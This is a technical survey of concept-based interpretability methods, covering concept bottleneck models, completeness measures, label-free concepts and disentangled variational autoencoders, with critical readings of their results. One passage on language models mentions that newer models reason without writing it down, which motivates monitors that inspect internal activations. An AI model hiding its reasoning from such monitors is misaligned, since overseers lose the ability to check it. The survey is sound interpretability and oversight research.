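Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, try to describe the whole network through concepts. They call a network f concept-decomposable if f(x) ≈ q(p(x)), where p turns an input into concept values and q turns those values into an answer. To extract p, they use a small set of images with concept labels to train a predictor for each concept at every layer. They keep the predictor with the lowest error for each concept, so colour can come from an early layer and shape from a late one. They then fit q, a decision tree or a logistic regression, to reproduce the network's answers from the predicted concepts. Fidelity is the share of new images on which q(p(x)) gives the same answer as the network.

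The method worked very well on dSprites, the dataset of white shapes. One network learned to recognise shape and another to recognise all 18 combinations of shape and size. With 100 labelled images, the copies reached fidelities of 100% and 99.3%. Concepts that a task did not need, such as position, were hard to predict from the network's layers. An older extraction method reached only 24.5% and 38.3%, but it is a weak baseline, since its 24.5% on shape is below the one third expected from guessing among three shapes.

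On the bird photographs, fidelity was only 74%. The original network identified 82.7% of birds correctly and the copy 70.8%. A concept bottleneck model, which the researchers used as an upper limit on the accuracy possible using concepts, identified 75.7%. They conclude that the network also uses information outside the 112 concepts. That seems likely, but errors in reading the concepts would also lower fidelity, and a quarter of the test images had at least four concepts wrong.

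Their suggestion for improving the network is less convincing. A logistic regression on the correct concept labels identified 96.4% of the birds, and one using only the 32 most important concepts still identified over 96%. The researchers infer that a network that learned these concepts properly could gain up to 14 percentage points. But these are class-level labels, so they can identify the species even when the photograph doesn't show enough to do so, and a network that works only from photographs can't achieve all of that gain.

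### How much a set of concepts explains

Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how well the network can do if it receives nothing but the concept scores. They keep the later part of the network, h, as it is and train a small network g to rebuild the layer's values from the scores. The completeness of the concepts is

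η = (accuracy using only the concepts − r) / (accuracy of the original network − r),

where r is the accuracy of random prediction, and the first accuracy is the best that any g can achieve. If the original is right 90% of the time, the concepts alone give 80% and guessing gives 50%, then η = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that outputs yes if an odd number of m independent yes-or-no concepts are true. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so any m − 1 concepts have a completeness of 0, while all m together have a completeness of 1. TCAV handles such cases badly because whether a concept raises or lowers the score depends on the others. The researchers divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much each concept adds to completeness over all the orders in which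 the concepts could be added. With two concepts, whichever comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets 0.5.

For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the part of the score that depends on the concept is easy to compute. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that no g is needed, because the best strategy is to guess the network's more common answer for inputs with the concept and its more common answer for inputs without it. Suppose half the images are striped, and the network labels 90% of those and 30% of the rest "zebra". Guessing from stripes then matches the network 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of the time. The match would also be 80% if the network labeled 70% of the images without stripes "zebra", but always guessing "zebra" would then do just as well. So the choice of r matters. If r is 50%, the accuracy of a coin flip,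 stripes get credit for accuracy that requires no concept.

Completeness also does not measure whether a direction matches its name. A set of meaningless directions can get a perfect score if g can rebuild the layer from them.

### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

That problem becomes serious when people use the concepts to make predictions. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps most of a trained network frozen. It converts the values f(x) at a late layer into concept scores, typically by measuring how far they lie along each concept's direction, and a simple classifier trained on these scores predicts the answer. A user can see, for example, that "striped" and "four legs" counted in favour of "zebra". The directions can come from a separate dataset with concept labels, from the text vectors of a model such as CLIP, or from labels that such a model gives to the task's own images.

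The usual evidence for these models is that they are nearly as accurate as the original network. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* shows that this is weak evidence by replacing the concept directions with random ones on a standard set of everyday images in 100 classes. Accuracy rose with the number of directions, and models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions. Tapli and colleagues got a similar result using random strings of letters.

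The paper gives a mathematical reason. Suppose the layer has thousands of values, but they vary together so that 50 numbers describe them all. Fifty random scores then give 50 equations in 50 unknowns. A classifier can in effect solve these equations, recover the layer's original values and predict from them.

To look at the concepts themselves, the researchers used Elements, a dataset of drawn objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. They trained the underlying network on images with several objects and then built bottleneck models to sort single objects into 36 classes. Because they knew the true concepts, they could replace the trained final classifier, which can adapt to wrong concepts, with a fixed, correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

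| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, similar images (set 1) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True labels, similar images (set 2) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random noise, task images | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
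| CLIP's labels, task images | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3's labels, task images | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO's labels, task images | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

All eight models look excellent with a trained classifier, but with the correct rule the last one does barely better than guessing, which would be right 3% of the time. Its concept accuracy of 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so "no" is the right answer for most concepts. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts in these artificial drawings, which are unlike the photographs it was trained on. On the first set of similar images, concept accuracy is poor but the result under the correct rule is almost perfect. The model's directions for that set were nearly identical to the true ones (a cosine similarity of 0.97), so it probably ranked the images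 correctly but put the dividing line between yes and no in the wrong place.

The paper identifies two causes of wrong concepts. The first is that a concept can look different in the images used to teach it than in the task's images. Averaged over all concepts, the directions learned from very different images, such as abstract patterns, were 98% accurate on images of that kind but only 77% accurate on the task's objects. Researchers can estimate this risk without concept labels for the task by training a classifier on the network's internal values to tell the two sets of images apart. If the classifier is wrong in a share ε of cases, the estimated distance between the sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier only guesses and 1.8 if it errs 5% of the time. The correlation between this distance and the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9, although the researchers compared only four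 sets of images.

The other cause is systematic error in the labels. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, which is why 25% noise did so little damage. But if a labeller says "boat" whenever there is water, a direction for water fits the labels better than one for boats. The researchers propose measuring how strongly the errors correlate with the network's internal values. This measure separates random from systematic errors, but it looks doubtful as a way to choose a labeller. The average correlations were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and the paper concludes that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. The differences are tiny, and Grounding DINO also produced the model that scored 4% under the correct rule.

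### Large language models in 2026

The same linear methods work on language models, which hold a vector of internal values for every piece of text at every layer. But a linear classifier detects only what it was trained to detect, and its output is just a number or a label. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible approach, in which a second language model learns to answer open-ended questions about these vectors. Other tools are still linear but don't require a list of concepts chosen in advance. The Jacobian lens, developed at the AI company Anthropic, uses averaged derivatives to build one linear map per layer, which turns the internal values into words. A refined version (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*) leaves out groups of values that give noisy readings, and was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

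Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a language model's activation vectors into whole paragraphs. They train two copies of a language model together. One describes a vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *natural language autoencoders*, they use this indirect method because nobody knows what a vector really encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with. The rebuilt vectors captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

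This is much like a completeness score for text and has the same weakness, because a description can help rebuild a vector without being true. The researchers limit the problem by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the writer for drifting too far. The descriptions still contain invented details. For a text about a dynasty, one might name a king who does not appear in it. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

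The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker, and the researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

They also tested whether the model used what the descriptions mentioned. When the model was writing a rhyme about a hungry animal, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit", the word that later ended the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's internal values. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about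 half the time, so the description captured something the model used, but probably not all of it. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less effort into explaining networks completely and more into safety work that could help within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so good monitors that inspect the internal values directly are more urgently needed.

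## Building a network that predicts through concepts

Researchers can read concepts out of a trained network only if it happens to have learned them. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because it is trained on the concepts from the start.

### Three ways to train two predictors

Koh and colleagues divide the network into a concept predictor g, which turns an image x into k concept values, and a label predictor f, which turns those values into an answer:

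ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Almost any network can be converted by resizing one layer to k neurons, one per concept. Training requires images with both concept labels c and correct answers y, but the finished model needs only the image. If L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the answer, there are three ways to train the two parts:

| Scheme | What training minimises, summed over the examples |
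|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) for g; separately, L_Y(f(c), y) for f |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) for g; then L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f, with g fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) for both at once |

In independent training, f learns from correct concept labels. This suits a model whose users will correct many concepts, because f then receives the kind of input it was trained on. Without corrections, f receives g's mistakes and intermediate values, which its training never included. Sequential training fixes this by training f on g's predictions, so f can learn to give little weight to a concept that g often gets wrong.

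Joint training also lets errors in the answer change g. The number λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained without the concept labels, and as λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Joint training can improve accuracy by adjusting the concept values to the task, but this adjustment can also make the values match their concept names less closely.

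### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tried all three schemes on two tasks. The first was to predict the severity of knee arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 data points from a study of people at risk of the disease. The ten concepts were features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second task was to identify the 200 species in CUB, the bird photographs with 112 attributes.

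The table shows root mean square error for knees, which is roughly the typical distance from the correct value, and the share of wrong predictions for birds. The ordinary network doesn't predict concepts, so its concept errors come from linear classifiers fitted to its layers after training.

| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
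| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but on the bird task it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other schemes. The concept predictions were far more accurate than those read out of the ordinary network, although an error of 3.4% over 112 attributes means nearly four wrong attributes per bird on average.

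The knee task is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The researchers offer a partial explanation based on a simplified, linear version of the problem with d input values and k concepts. If the noise in the concepts has variance σ_C² and the noise in the answers has variance σ_Y², then with many training examples the independent model's avoidable error is at most

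[(k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

times that of the ordinary model. With a tenth as many concepts as inputs, and a variance four times as large in the answers as in the concepts, the ratio is (0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.28. The bottleneck helps most when there are few concepts and their labels are cleaner than the answers.

Concepts can also make a network less dependent on accidental clues. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, and for the test they shuffled the pairings. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50%. Because several species share each attribute, each attribute appeared against several backgrounds during training and was less closely tied to any one of them. The bottleneck models' error was still high, and the researchers warn that the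 benefit depends on the concepts used and on what changes between training and test.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a linear label predictor with invented weights decides whether arthritis is severe:

score = 2 × narrow joint + 4 × bone spur + 1 × calcification − 3.

The probability of severe arthritis is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For one X-ray, the concept predictor gives the values 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. The score is 0.8 + 3.6 + 0.2 − 3 = 1.6, so the probability is 83%, and most of the evidence comes from the bone spur. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0, leaving the other two values unchanged. The score falls to −2 and the probability to 12%, so the answer changes from severe to not severe.

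Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected from its training. A joint model with λ = 0.01 gave so little weight to concept errors that corrections made its answers slightly worse.

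Corrections also helped less when f was linear, as in the example above, than when it was a small three-layer network, though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. The researchers couldn't explain this difference, but it suggests that accuracy on concepts and answers is not enough to predict how a model will respond to users' corrections.

For the birds, the sequential and joint models pass on raw scores with no natural value for "true" or "false", so the researchers set a corrected score to the 95th or 5th percentile of the training data. Corrections helped more when a joint model passed on probabilities instead, but its error without corrections was 22.4% rather than 19.9%. Correcting several groups of attributes greatly improved accuracy. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and answers with the attributes of the species, though only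 for parts visible in the photograph.

### Hard concepts and concept vectors

When a model passes on 0.9 instead of "yes", f could use the exact number for more than how likely the concept is. For example, f could learn that 0.93 tends to go with one species and 0.88 with another, which is a form of concept leakage. Hard concept bottleneck models give f only zeros and ones, so it never sees the exact probability. Some round each probability, while others average the answer over random yes-or-no draws. In the arthritis example, rounding gives 0, 1 and 0, which produces a score of 1 and a probability of 73%, so the possible narrowing of the joint no longer counts.

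Hard concepts can reduce accuracy, but the loss is sometimes small. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) found that the hard version identified 67.3% of birds, compared with 67.5% for the ordinary version. On images from 100 everyday classes, the hard version identified 38.0% and the ordinary version 39.3%.

Other models relax the assumption that the concepts contain everything the task requires. The simplest approach is to add some neurons without names to the bottleneck. This improves accuracy, but corrections then have little effect, because f can get much of its information from the unnamed neurons. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, instead give each concept two vectors, both computed from the image, one for when the concept is present (v⁺) and one for when it is absent (v⁻). If the predicted probability of the concept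 is p, the label predictor receives

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻.

If v⁺ = (2, 1), v⁻ = (−1, 0) and p = 0.1, the mixture is (−0.7, 0.1). A user who says the concept is present changes it to (2, 1). To prepare the model for such changes, the researchers replace each predicted probability with the true label in a random quarter of cases during training.

The extra capacity helps most when concepts are missing or when the answer is not a weighted sum of them. In a test on celebrity portraits with only six concepts for 256 classes, the concept embedding model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network without concepts. It also responded well to corrections.

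The evidence that its vectors are interpretable is less convincing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on 28 of the bird attributes and found that a linear classifier could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94% accuracy. They consider this a strength, but the attributes of a species are correlated, and a vector named after wing colour is harder to interpret if it also contains information about the beak. The model also lost little accuracy when given a few wrong corrections. The researchers suggest that the vectors for the wrong value still carry information about the task. This is useful when experts make mistakes, but it means a user can contradict the model about a concept and the answer may hardly change. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these models may be less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks for this reason.

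### Label-free models and the linearity problem

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) do not need labelled concepts. They prompt the language model GPT-3 to list the important features of each class, things often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. They then filter out long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too similar to the class names, and concepts that CLIP barely detects in the training images.

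The researchers then take a trained network, whose internal values for an image x are f(x), and fit a matrix W_c that turns these values into concept scores. Here f is the trained network, not the label predictor. Each concept's score should rise and fall with CLIP's score for the same phrase, and the fit gives strong responses the most weight. They drop concepts whose scores match CLIP's poorly. A second matrix, W_F, predicts the class using only 25 to 35 concepts per class, so that a person can read the result.

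This was the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Using 4,505 concepts, it identified 72.0% of the images, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On birds, the figures were 74.3% and 76.7%. But a score that matches CLIP's may not measure the concept it is named after. *CHOQOLATE* shows that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise together, so a close-up of a cat's face can score high for "tail".

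The design also has what Tapli and colleagues call the linearity problem. As in their experiment with random strings of letters, W_c and W_F combine into a single matrix, so the concepts between them may have no effect on the prediction. Suppose the network has only two internal values, a₁ and a₂, and the best score for a class is a₁. If someone defines two meaningless concepts, c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂, the classifier can still recover the best score as (c₁ + c₂)/2, whatever the concepts are called.

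*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if the classes are linearly separable, a number of random, meaningless concepts proportional to the number of internal values is enough for this shortcut, with high probability. The label-free model for ImageNet has more than twice as many concepts as the 2,048 values they come from. The paper proposes arranging the concepts in a decision tree, with a separate set at each branching point. With m branching points, the shortcut needs about m times as many random concepts, which makes it harder but doesn't rule it out.

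The original models of Koh and colleagues don't collapse like this, because their concept predictors are deep, nonlinear networks. The nonlinear step that Tapli and colleagues add computes the concepts in two stages and sets negative values to zero in between. This step makes the model less accurate even with relevant concepts. On 100 everyday classes, the model identified 82.3% of images, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier using the same internal values. Also training the model to match the linear classifier's scores raised its accuracy to 85.5%. On photographs of places, this additional training raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, still far below the linear classifier's 47.3%.

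The repair is only partial. Even after the 25-point drop with meaningless concepts, the model still classified roughly 60% of the everyday images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. Nonlinearity removes the algebraic shortcut, but the concept scores can evidently still carry plenty of information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. Tapli and colleagues say that models trained by imitation need further checks for leakage.

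### When one correction should change other concepts

In the arthritis example, correcting the bone spur did not change the other concepts. Standard models assume that concepts are independent once the image is known, so correcting one doesn't update the rest. This wastes information when concepts are related. In photographs of birds, for example, a black crown usually comes with a black throat, so confirming the crown also gives evidence about the throat.

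Earlier models allowed for such dependence in less convenient ways. Autoregressive models predict concepts in a fixed order, so a correction directly changes only later ones. Stochastic models give the concept scores a joint bell-shaped distribution, and have to approximate the effect of a correction. Park instead assumes that every image belongs to one of K hidden types, each with a typical combination of concepts, and that concepts are independent within a type. The network predicts the probability π_k of each type and the probability p_kj of concept j within it. The overall probability of the concept is

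p(c_j = 1) = Σ_k π_k p_kj.

When a user supplies some concepts, the model multiplies each π_k by the probability L_k of those concepts within type k and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π_k′ = π_k L_k / Σ_l π_l L_l.

For example, suppose there are two types, "black bird" with probability 0.3 and "other" with probability 0.7. A black crown and a black throat each have probability 0.9 in the first type and 0.1 in the second. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If a user then confirms a black crown, the probability of "black bird" rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.74. This update makes the throat prediction worse for a tern, which has a black cap and a white throat, so the model needs enough types to cover such combinations.

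Park simulated users who always correct the most uncertain concept first. After five corrections, the new model identified 96.9% of birds, a stochastic model 87.5% and a hard bottleneck 76.8%. The class-level labels probably explain much of this advantage, because a few corrected concepts can nearly determine the species. On two sets of everyday images, where the labels came from CLIP, the new model led the best stochastic model by only 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points, averaged over all stages of correction.

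*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) organises the concepts by cause and effect. The researchers object that an ordinary bottleneck treats every concept as a direct cause of the answer. If a model uses both smoking and coughing to diagnose lung cancer, a reader may conclude that suppressing the cough would reduce the risk. In their model, smoking might lead to bronchitis and bronchitis to shortness of breath. Each concept with known causes is a weighted sum of them, with weights that depend on the input. Correcting the model's value for bronchitis changes its value for shortness of breath but not for smoking.

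The causal graph can come from an expert or an automatic procedure. In the automatic procedure, an algorithm looks for links in the data, and a language model with access to relevant documents either sets the direction of links whose direction the data don't determine or removes those links. In tests with known true graphs, this procedure produced one wrong link when the true graph had 8 links, and 22 when it had 66.

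In one experiment, all odd digits were green in the training images, and all even digits were green in the test images. Every model failed on the test images at first. When the digit was corrected, the causal model could tell whether it was odd or even about 90% of the time. It improved more than any other model because the language model had removed the link from colour. In another test, the researchers built a biased hiring rule in which attractiveness affected the decision only through a variable called "qualified". Fixing "qualified" completely removed the effect of attractiveness in the causal model, but not in the ordinary and stochastic bottlenecks.

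However, the graph doesn't show everything that affects the answer. When De Felice and colleagues removed some concepts from a simulated medical task, an ordinary bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, while the causal model's stayed at 71%. They explain that their model passes on leftover information from the input. That information reaches the answer through the weights, so users can't see it in the graph.

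Park's model and the causal model also respond differently when a user corrects an effect. If the user corrects "cough" to yes, Park's model can raise the probability that the patient smokes, while the causal model leaves it unchanged. De Felice and colleagues treat a correction as a special case of an intervention, do(cough = yes), and making someone cough would not make them a smoker. But the user has usually just observed something about the patient, and an observed effect is evidence about its causes. Park's model is therefore better suited to improving a prediction, provided that the correlations in the training data still hold. The causal model is the right one for predicting what a treatment would change, and it is safer when correlations are accidental, as with the green digits.

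### Do the explanations help people?

Real users may not always correct the right concept, as simulated users do. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two online studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using six concepts that included "time pressure" and "reply request", which are partly a matter of opinion. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using concepts that are easier to check, such as "striped chest".

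The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of support and showed them ten items. The model was right about eight of these and wrong about two. Participants received no feedback, and the five most accurate people in each group won a bonus of £5. These were the shares of correct answers:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
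| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were better than none, with no significant differences between them. For sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, but they were not significantly better than showing the model's answer alone. The model would have scored 80% without a person, so even the best combination of the two added little.

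Seeing the concepts did help people when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, 68% of people who saw the concepts answered correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw only the model's answer. Being able to change the concepts didn't improve this result further.

People mostly used corrections as intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. For emails, they changed 22% and 9%. But about a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which is better than with the model's answer alone, though the difference is barely significant (p = 0.049).

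Bogani and colleagues use this comparison to conclude that interactive concepts can improve on an unexplained answer. The comparison is weak evidence, because people who chose to make corrections may already have been more careful. They reply that leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference for emails. That is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out that careful people benefit more when the concepts are easy to check.

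Conditions in the sparrow study were also unusually good. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. They excluded more than a third of their recruits for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the browser tab. Even so, when asked whether the model could outperform a novice, participants who had corrected concepts rated it lower than those who had seen only its answer. The same happened with emails, and the researchers suspect that seeing the model get concepts wrong reduced people's trust in it.

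## Using disentangled generative factors to learn concepts

A concept bottleneck model learns only labelled properties. Research on disentangled representations instead aims to recover the generative factors from the images alone. If this worked, we would need only a few labels to identify which variable represents "size" and which represents "horizontal position".

### Variational autoencoders

Most attempts use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. An encoder turns an image x into a representation M, and a decoder tries to redraw the image from M. For each variable, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve they describe. Training maximises

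E[log p(x | M)] − KL(q(M | x) ‖ p(M)).

The first term rises as the redrawn images get better. The second compares the encoder's distribution for this image, q(M | x), with the prior p(M), a fixed distribution that usually makes the variables independent standard normals. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a single variable with a standard normal prior, it equals

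½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds no penalty, but it contains no information about the image. To convey fairly precisely that a shape is far to the right, the encoder might need μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, which adds a penalty of 3.8. Training therefore favours using a variable only if it improves the redrawing by more than the penalty it adds.

The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. With β = 4, the same variable costs 15.2. Averaged over all images, the KL term is the sum of two parts,

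I(x; M) + KL(q(M) ‖ p(M)),

where q(M) is the distribution of M over the whole dataset. A large β therefore limits how much information M holds about the image, and it pushes the variables towards independence, because they are independent in the prior. The hope is that the cheapest set of independent variables has one for each factor. Two popular variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, put no extra weight on the first part and instead add a penalty for dependence between the variables.

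### Why images alone are not enough

Independence alone does little to identify the true generative factors, because many sets of variables are independent. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the true set cannot be identified from unlabelled images without further assumptions about the data and the method.

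The core of the argument is easiest to see with two factors, G1 and G2, that are independent and standard normal. Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

M1 = (G1 + G2)/√2, M2 = (G2 − G1)/√2.

Each new variable has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so M1 and M2, like G1 and G2, are independent standard normals. Given a decoder that generates images from G1 and G2, a second decoder can convert M1 and M2 back to G1 and G2 and then apply the first. It produces the same images with the same probabilities. The two models therefore fit any set of images equally well, however large the set, even though changing G1 alone changes both M1 and M2.

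Factors that don't follow a bell curve avoid this problem if the data are a simple linear mixture of them, but not if the decoder is as flexible as a neural network. The proof converts each factor to its percentile and then to the corresponding value of a standard normal, rotates the axes, and converts back. Suppose a shape is at the 50th percentile horizontally and the 84th vertically. The normal values are 0 and 1, which become 0.71 and 0.71 after a 45-degree rotation, so both new variables are at the 76th percentile. If the shape then moves horizontally to the 84th percentile, the new variables go to the 92nd and 50th percentiles. Both change even though only one original factor did, yet over the whole dataset they are distributed exactly like the original factors. The same construction works for any number of independent factors that have a probability density.

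The theorem is about arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have a structure that leads some methods to the true factors anyway. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point of training.

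Some models were good, but identifying them required labels, because neither the quality of the reconstructed images nor any other label-free score picked them out reliably. Reusing the settings that had worked best on one dataset for another did at least as well as choosing settings at random in 59% of trials, where chance would be about 50%. The study also found no reliable sign that disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples, which had been one of the main arguments for disentanglement.

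### Labels, pairs and auxiliary variables

A few labels can distinguish G1 from M1 in the example above, because G1 matches the labels for horizontal position and M1 does not. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of using labels. The first is to train many models without labels and then use the labels to choose the best. On dSprites, 100 labelled images, about 0.01% of the dataset, were enough to make a good choice. The second is to add a term to the training objective that penalises mismatches with the labels. With the same 100 images, this gave better disentanglement, and it does not require training dozens of models.

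Reducing the labels for each factor to at most five values hardly affected the choice of models, and neither did replacing 10% of the labels with random ones. Labelling only two of the factors did more harm, so the researchers recommend rough labels for many factors over precise labels for a few.

Pairs of images can replace labels. Suppose two frames of a video show the same shape at the same height but in different horizontal positions. If G1 has risen by 1, M1 has risen by 0.71 and M2 has fallen by 0.71. A model that must explain the difference by changing a single variable can therefore use G1 and G2 but not the turned axes, M1 and M2. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) proves that it is enough to know how many factors differ within each pair, without knowing which ones. The proof assumes independent factors and a smooth, reversible process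 that turns factors into images. It also requires enough variety that two pairs sometimes share exactly one unchanged factor. With five factors, as in dSprites, this rules out a dataset in which every pair differs in only one factor, because any two such pairs share at least three unchanged factors.

In practice, even the number of changed factors is unknown, so their algorithm estimates it. For each variable, it computes the KL divergence between the encoder's outputs for the two images. It treats variables with divergences below the midpoint between the largest and smallest as unchanged, and replaces their two distributions with an average. If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 4.0 and 0.1, the midpoint is 2.05, so only the third variable is allowed to differ. In a study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, this method reliably produced disentangled representations, without labels for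 choosing among the models. Other kinds of partial information can also work, such as pairs that match in a known factor or pairs ranked by one. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides a theory of what each kind guarantees. Pairs don't provide names for the variables, so a person must still look at what each variable does or label a few examples.

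An auxiliary variable is extra information observed with each image, such as its time or class. Suppose it records which of two cameras took each photograph. With the first camera, the horizontal position has a variance of 1 and the vertical position a variance of 4, and with the second the variances are swapped. Within each camera's photographs, the two positions are independent, but the rotated variables M1 and M2 have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 for the first camera and −1.5 for the second. Requiring independence within each camera's photographs can therefore rule out M1 and M2. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) applies this idea in a variational autoencoder whose prior depends on the auxiliary variable, and proves that a prior that doesn't depend on any other variable always leaves the factors undetermined.

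The groups must differ in the right way. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes a version in which the auxiliary variable changes only the means. If the cameras differed only in where the typical shape appears, each would produce a round cloud with a different centre, and round clouds look the same after any rotation. The guarantee for a trained model also depends on rather idealised conditions, which *I Don't Need u* (2021) gives as unlimited data, networks flexible enough to represent any function, an encoder that can express the exact distribution, and training that finds the best possible solution.

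### When the factors are correlated

Correlation between the factors makes them harder to recover. When the factors are independent, the true axes fit the data as well as infinitely many others. Träuble and colleagues proved that if the factors are correlated but the prior treats the variables as independent, a model can match the data perfectly only if its variables are entangled, so the true axes no longer fit as well as the best alternatives.

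Half of the 3D-printed objects, for example, are round and half are red, but 41% are both because of how the two printers work. A model with one variable for shape and another for colour, drawn independently from the prior, would make only 25% of its objects round and red. It would predict the data worse than an entangled model by at least 0.32 bits per object, the mutual information between shape and colour. Training to predict the data well therefore works against disentanglement.

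Träuble and colleagues measured the effect by correlating object size with viewing angle in Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes. Their score shows how hard it is to separate two factors in the representation, so lower is better.

| Correlation | Size and viewing angle | Typical uncorrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

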